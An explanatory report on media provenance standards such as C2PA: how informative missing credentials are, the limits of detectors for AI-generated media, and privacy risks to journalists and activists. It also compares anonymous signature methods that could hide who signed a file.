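As more authentic media is signed, a missing credential can become stronger evidence that an item is fake. Suppose that 90 of every 100 items are authentic, 10 are fake, and no fake is signed. If a share *s* of the authentic items is signed, the authentic share of the unsigned items is 90(1 − *s*) / (90(1 − *s*) + 10).

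| Authentic items signed | Unsigned and authentic | Unsigned and fake | Authentic share of unsigned items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85.5 | 10 | 90% |
| 50% | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

The number of fakes is the same in every row, so unsigned media becomes less trustworthy on average only because more of the authentic media is signed. At AMP's proposed turning point, when just over half of media is signed, an unsigned item would still very probably be genuine. Under these assumptions, an unsigned item is more likely to be fake than genuine only when nearly 89% of authentic items are signed.

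How informative a missing credential is depends on the share of authentic media that still has credentials when it reaches viewers. If photographers signed 90% of authentic items but platforms stripped half of those credentials, only 45% would reach viewers with credentials, and about 83% of the items without them would be genuine. Forged signatures, which the example rules out, would make a missing credential even less informative.

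The average can also be badly wrong for particular people. In the last row of the table, suppose that 10 of the 100 items, nine authentic and one fake, come from a region where nobody owns a device that can sign. Of the 90 items from elsewhere, 81 are authentic and signed, and nine are fake and unsigned. Nine of the 19 unsigned items overall are authentic, which gives the 47% in the table. But 90% of the region's items are authentic, the same share as if credentials didn't exist, while every unsigned item from elsewhere is fake. A viewer who applies the 47% to a video from the region will wrongly distrust it.

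If viewers ignored missing credentials whenever the source couldn't have signed, forgers would take advantage by claiming that their fakes came from such sources. If all nine of the other fakes claimed to come from the region, 10 of the 19 items apparently from there would be fake, and the authentic share would be back to 47%. The exception works only if somebody can establish by other means where a video was filmed, for instance by matching buildings in it to satellite pictures or by speaking to the person who shot it. Human rights investigators can do this for important cases, but a person scrolling through a feed can't.

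One reply to the coverage objection avoids most of this problem. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues that provenance can raise confidence in verified items even if it can't classify everything else, and recommends starting where authenticity matters most, such as official announcements, election information and widely seen news. This is close to AMP's original purpose. A voter who wants to know whether an election office really announced a change of polling place needs that office to sign its announcements, whether or not other people sign their photos. The reply is weaker for evidence from bystanders, who usually can't plan to sign.

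### Detectors for the rest

Because so much media will remain unsigned, Young and colleagues keep AI detectors as a last resort. But at today's levels of signing, even a good detector would wrongly flag many genuine items. According to the report, a detector could be right roughly 95% of the time when nobody is trying to fool it. If that accuracy applied to both real and fake items, the detector would flag 9.5 of the 10 fakes in the first row of the table and about 4.3 of the 85.5 genuine unsigned items, so nearly a third of the items it flagged would be real.

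Existing tools are often worse. Media Innovation reported that, of the images in Uravation's data with a record of AI generation, only 39.9% scored 70 or more when the checker judged them by appearance. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled five of them.

Microsoft's researchers have had some success in making detectors harder to fool. In experiments that Young and colleagues describe, training a detector on manipulated images cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 41% to 2%. Young and colleagues expect this to stop less sophisticated attackers. They also advise companies to give only trusted partners access to their detectors, limit the number of queries and withhold confidence scores. Ordinary viewers would then have to rely on a journalist or investigator to use the best detectors for them.

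A detector can also be used to discredit a genuine picture, even when it works correctly. Someone can make a near-copy of a real photo with an AI generator, then present the detector's result for the copy as proof that the original is fake. Young and colleagues write that the only reliable protection against claims that real media is fake is a digital signature on the original. People who couldn't sign their recordings don't have that protection.

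Young and colleagues examined whether the tools would reduce harm as well as whether they work technically. In an internal analysis, they considered 14 categories of risk, including disinformation, harassment, fraud and the "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest people gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake. They assessed how far provenance, watermarks and fingerprints might deter attackers or help platforms block harmful content. Combining the methods could bring additional benefits, but for some categories the expected benefit of each method was low. Young and colleagues don't name those categories, so it is unclear whether disinformation is one of them.

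## Privacy and human-rights concerns

Some of the people who most need to prove that a recording is genuine would be in danger if the proof identified them, such as someone who films soldiers shooting civilians or an employee who films an employer breaking the law. WITNESS was working on this problem before C2PA existed, but it supports provenance. In comments on the EU's draft code of practice for AI output, WITNESS (2026) asked that provenance data contain no personally identifiable information by default, leaving people to choose whether to add their names. Once the code was finished, WITNESS complained that it only encourages companies to record where content came from and what changed, and called for the next version to require this.

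WITNESS doesn't expect provenance records to be enough. *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* (Castellanos and Santos, 2026) describes its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts.

### From ProofMode to C2PA's harms assessment

Since 2012 WITNESS has worked with the Guardian Project, a group that develops privacy software, on tools such as ProofMode, which helps people capture and verify digital evidence. In 2019 WITNESS published *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*, which listed fourteen issues that designers of provenance systems should settle early. It joined C2PA when the coalition was founded in 2021 and helped write its guiding principles, which cover privacy and possible misuse. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory (2025), in *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards*, recall that helping write the principles made later arguments easier,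 because WITNESS could cite what the companies had already accepted.

WITNESS also pushed C2PA to create a Threats and Harms Task Force and co-chairs it. WITNESS led the task force's harms assessment and consulted people in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok. The assessment lists 38 potential harms, with actions to prevent or reduce each one. An early version, C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment*, included the risk that somebody could track viewers when their software fetched provenance data from the cloud. The task force scored this harm "high" on four measures and "moderate" on a fifth.

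Version 1.0 of the standard let people sign under a pseudonym and delete sensitive information from a manifest later. WITNESS's *Potentially systematic provenance and authenticity infrastructure* (2022) welcomed both features but warned that companies could still build products that required a personal identifier.

Many of the privacy recommendations are in guidance documents that developers are free to ignore. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory thought it too early to tell whether companies would give these recommendations much weight against commercial pressures. They also worried that a company might cite the guidance, without following it, as proof that it had dealt with human rights. They wanted a body independent of C2PA, its member companies and the certificate issuers to review products that comply with the standard but harm people. This body could recommend that an issuer revoke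 a product's certificate.

### How credentials could expose people

In July 2026 WITNESS published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, with Jacobo Castellanos as lead author. It contains seven adversarial scenarios, invented stories about how credentials could harm people. About thirty experts reviewed the work, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026), and a companion paper presents the technical research. Such scenarios can show that a harm is possible, but not how often it happens.

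Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes a scenario about a documentary filmmaker whose distributors require software that supports C2PA. When she installs it, she enters her name, email address and country, as she would for any program. By default, the software adds these details to the credentials of every file she exports. The option to turn this off is in an advanced settings panel she has never opened. Months later, she happens to film a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition. She tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file's credentials contain her name.

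In this hypothetical case, nobody attacks the system and every part works as designed. A signed record is harder to deny than a name in ordinary photo metadata, which is unsigned and easy to disown. Platforms that strip credentials would have protected her, but she sent the file directly. The press freedom group could also remove the manifest before publishing the clip, but she is in danger if someone hostile gets the file first or if the group doesn't know to check for a manifest.

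C2PA had warned of this kind of failure in its harms documentation, noting that products might add sensitive information automatically and that even a compliant product might hide that it was doing so.

Many files together can also reveal an identity that no single file does. In another scenario, a human rights organisation signs its videos under its own name in safe countries and omits the name in a conflict zone. Both sets of manifests list the same uncommon software. A government searches an index of published manifests, finds the match and combines it with what it already knows about where the organisation works. In a further scenario, a state collects months of an activist photographer's manifests and uses their times and places to map the photographer's movements.

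Governments could require people to disclose their identity. In one story, an "anti-disinformation" law lets officials trace a reporter who has exposed government wrongdoing. WITNESS points out that, without any change to the C2PA standard, a state could make journalists register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. It thinks the more likely danger in the near term is a well-meaning regulator who requires credentials without understanding what else the requirement makes possible.

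This warning also applies to WITNESS's own request for mandatory provenance in the EU. Requiring AI companies to record that their tool made or changed a picture doesn't expose a journalist with a camera. But it could if lawmakers extended the requirement to all media, or if companies complied by using software that also recorded the user's account. The warning and the request are compatible only if the law specifies what the record must leave out.

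The fourth route to harm is server records. A camera or editing program may contact outside servers to get a time stamp, check a certificate or store a manifest, and a viewer's software may contact them to check a file. The server can then log the user's internet address and approximate location, the time, and the item involved. WITNESS objects that the specifications contain no consent mechanism or opt-out for these connections.

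In the remaining scenarios that Techdirt describes, credentials reveal a local newsroom's secret part in a foreign partner's investigation and identify a video producer who had taken care to stay anonymous. In *When AI Transparency Tools Might Endanger Human Rights*, Phillips (2026) mentions another scenario in which someone is refused a role on ideological grounds in connection with verifying online content.

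### Opt-in use, redaction and the separate identity extension

C2PA's first reply is that credentials are optional. Its guidance tells developers to explain what data they collect and to get the creator's clear consent first. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a technical review published in September 2025 by the American research group World Privacy Forum, found that products could override these protections and that C2PA's designers could not enforce them. The filmmaker's software company could say that she consented when she filled in the form.

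C2PA now assesses products for security through a conformance programme, which it didn't have when it wrote the guidance. The programme could also require products to leave out personal details unless the user adds them to a particular file. That would have prevented the filmmaker's problem without new cryptography.

The second reply is redaction, which lets someone delete a photo's location, for example, while keeping the camera details. According to the World Privacy Forum, nobody can redact the record of actions such as cropping or publishing, because C2PA considers it essential to the file's history. The forum adds that the new manifest shows that someone removed information, and may show what type.

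The watermarks and fingerprints that help viewers find lost manifests create a more serious limit. They can also lead viewers to an older manifest in a database, made before the creator deleted the sensitive part, so creators can rely less on redaction as the recovery system improves. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* recommends telling creators about this trade-off, but a warning helps only people who know in advance that they will need to hide something, and the filmmaker didn't know that until she had filmed the confrontation.

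C2PA has also taken personal identity out of its core standard. Since version 2.0, released in January 2024, the signer has been hardware or software. For users who want to name a person or organisation, C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* refers developers to a separate extension from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). The extension's main tool is the identity assertion, which CAWG approved in September 2024. The assertion lets a person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and state their role in making the file.

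Keeping identity out of the main C2PA specification does some good, since a camera can now sign a picture without recording who held it. But a company can still enable C2PA and the CAWG extension together, and the filmmaker's software added her name through that extension. C2PA still needs the extension because audiences often judge news by who published it.

AMP offered newsrooms simpler protection because the publisher signed the finished report. Viewers saw the broadcaster's name and didn't need the reporter's. A newsroom can protect a confidential source similarly by checking the source's video, removing its manifest and signing a new one.

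If a newsroom withholds a camera's provenance data to protect a source, viewers have only the newsroom's word that the video is authentic. The newsroom still knows who the source is, and a court may order it to disclose the name. People who can't persuade a newsroom to take their video get no protection.

### Four ways to hide the signer

Paquin, who worked with England on Microsoft's 2026 report, has looked for signatures that preserve the camera's evidence while hiding the person's identity. In the post *Where are you from*, Paquin (2025) accepted that signing all images and videos would have "significant privacy implications", including for newsrooms that need to protect journalists and sources. C2PA signatures use X.509 certificates, which their issuers can always recognise later. Paquin compares four ways around this problem.

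Signers can make their own pseudonymous certificate and publish it, for example on their website. An artist who works under a false name could use one to show that several pictures came from the same person. There is no outside issuer who could trace the artist, and the current standard supports the method. But anyone can link all the pictures signed with the certificate, so one mistake that reveals the artist's name connects it to all of them. The certificate also doesn't prove the owner's job or employer, and ordinary checking tools are likely to show a warning because no recognised issuer backs it.

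A **one-use certificate** signs a single file. Google's Pixel 10 uses a new one for each photo, so a viewer can't use the certificates to tell that two photos came from the same phone. The current standard also supports one-use certificates. The issuer can still recognise every certificate, and whether one can be traced to a person depends on what records the issuer keeps and who can demand them.

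**Unlinkable signatures** remove the issuer's advantage. Paquin's leading candidate is BBS, a signature scheme that the Internet Engineering Task Force is standardising. Suppose a news agency gives each photographer a digital credential containing their name, employer and country. For each picture, the photographer uses the credential to compute a new proof that reveals only the employer. Viewers learn that someone with a credential from the agency signed the picture, but neither they nor the agency can tell from the proof which photographer it was. C2PA would have to change its standard to allow this.

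The last method uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The camera signs the file in the normal way. Software then replaces the signature with a proof that a valid certificate from a trusted issuer signed this exact file. The proof omits the serial number, public key and other details that could identify the certificate, so neither viewers nor the issuer can trace the signer from it. The original signature follows the existing standard, but current validators can't read the anonymised version.

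| Method | Can viewers link two files? | Can the issuer trace the signer? | Does the current standard support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous certificate | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| One-use certificate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unlinkable signature (BBS) | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | No | Partly |

Paquin has published working prototypes of the last two methods, though the BBS version uses a demonstration issuer and a toy credential. The zero-knowledge method looks easier to introduce because camera makers could keep their existing keys and certificates, but validators would still need an update. The two methods that work today leave the most traceable information.

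Stronger anonymity also makes mistakes harder to correct. After the Nikon failure, Nikon could revoke the certificates it had issued. But if software has already removed a certificate's serial number from a file, a validator can't tell whether that certificate was later revoked. Similarly, if a news agency can't tell which photographer signed a picture, nobody can force it to name them from the signature, but the agency also has no way to find out who signed a fake.

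### What depends on law and product design

Paquin's methods hide the signer's certificate but leave the rest of the file unchanged. A proof that the signer works for a news agency offers little protection if the agency has only two photographers in a besieged city. The manifest may still name an unusual program, which is how the human rights organisation was exposed in WITNESS's scenario, and the view in the picture may reveal the window it was taken from.

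Engineers can reduce the logging of viewers by designing validators to download the full list of revoked certificates and search it on the viewer's device. A validator could then check for revocation without revealing to any server which file the viewer is checking. But companies have to choose to build validators this way, and some may prefer to collect the data.

No signature scheme can keep people anonymous if the law requires their names. A government that wants to identify journalists can refuse to recognise anonymous credentials or ban publishing without a named one. C2PA's list of responses includes lobbying for legislation that avoids such misuse. Lobbying may influence a regulator who hasn't thought about privacy, but it is unlikely to stop a government that wants surveillance.

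Copyright could create similar pressure in democracies. In October 2026 WITNESS and Digital Medusa, an internet governance group, urged the European Commission to reject the use of C2PA for copyright management. According to WITNESS's *Policy submissions & advisory opinions*, they argued that C2PA was designed to show provenance and authenticity, and that using it to manage copyright could endanger creators' privacy, anonymity and safety. C2PA (2026) had said in January that rights management was outside the scope of its standard, but that third parties could extend the standard to meet other needs.

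The objection is reasonable because a viewer may not need to know who filmed a video to check whether it is genuine, whereas a rights holder usually needs to be identifiable to be paid. The World Privacy Forum found that some C2PA users want creators' identities attached to their work at all times. Separate records would let a photographer claim payment for one picture and stay anonymous in the next, provided that no law or distributor required both records.

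Commercial pressure can have much the same effect as a mandate. The filmmaker in WITNESS's scenario used C2PA software because her distributors insisted on it. If platforms also give more prominence to media with a verified origin, as Paquin expects they might, creators who stay anonymous could lose part of their audience. Platforms could avoid this by giving media with a valid anonymous signature the same prominence as media with a named one.
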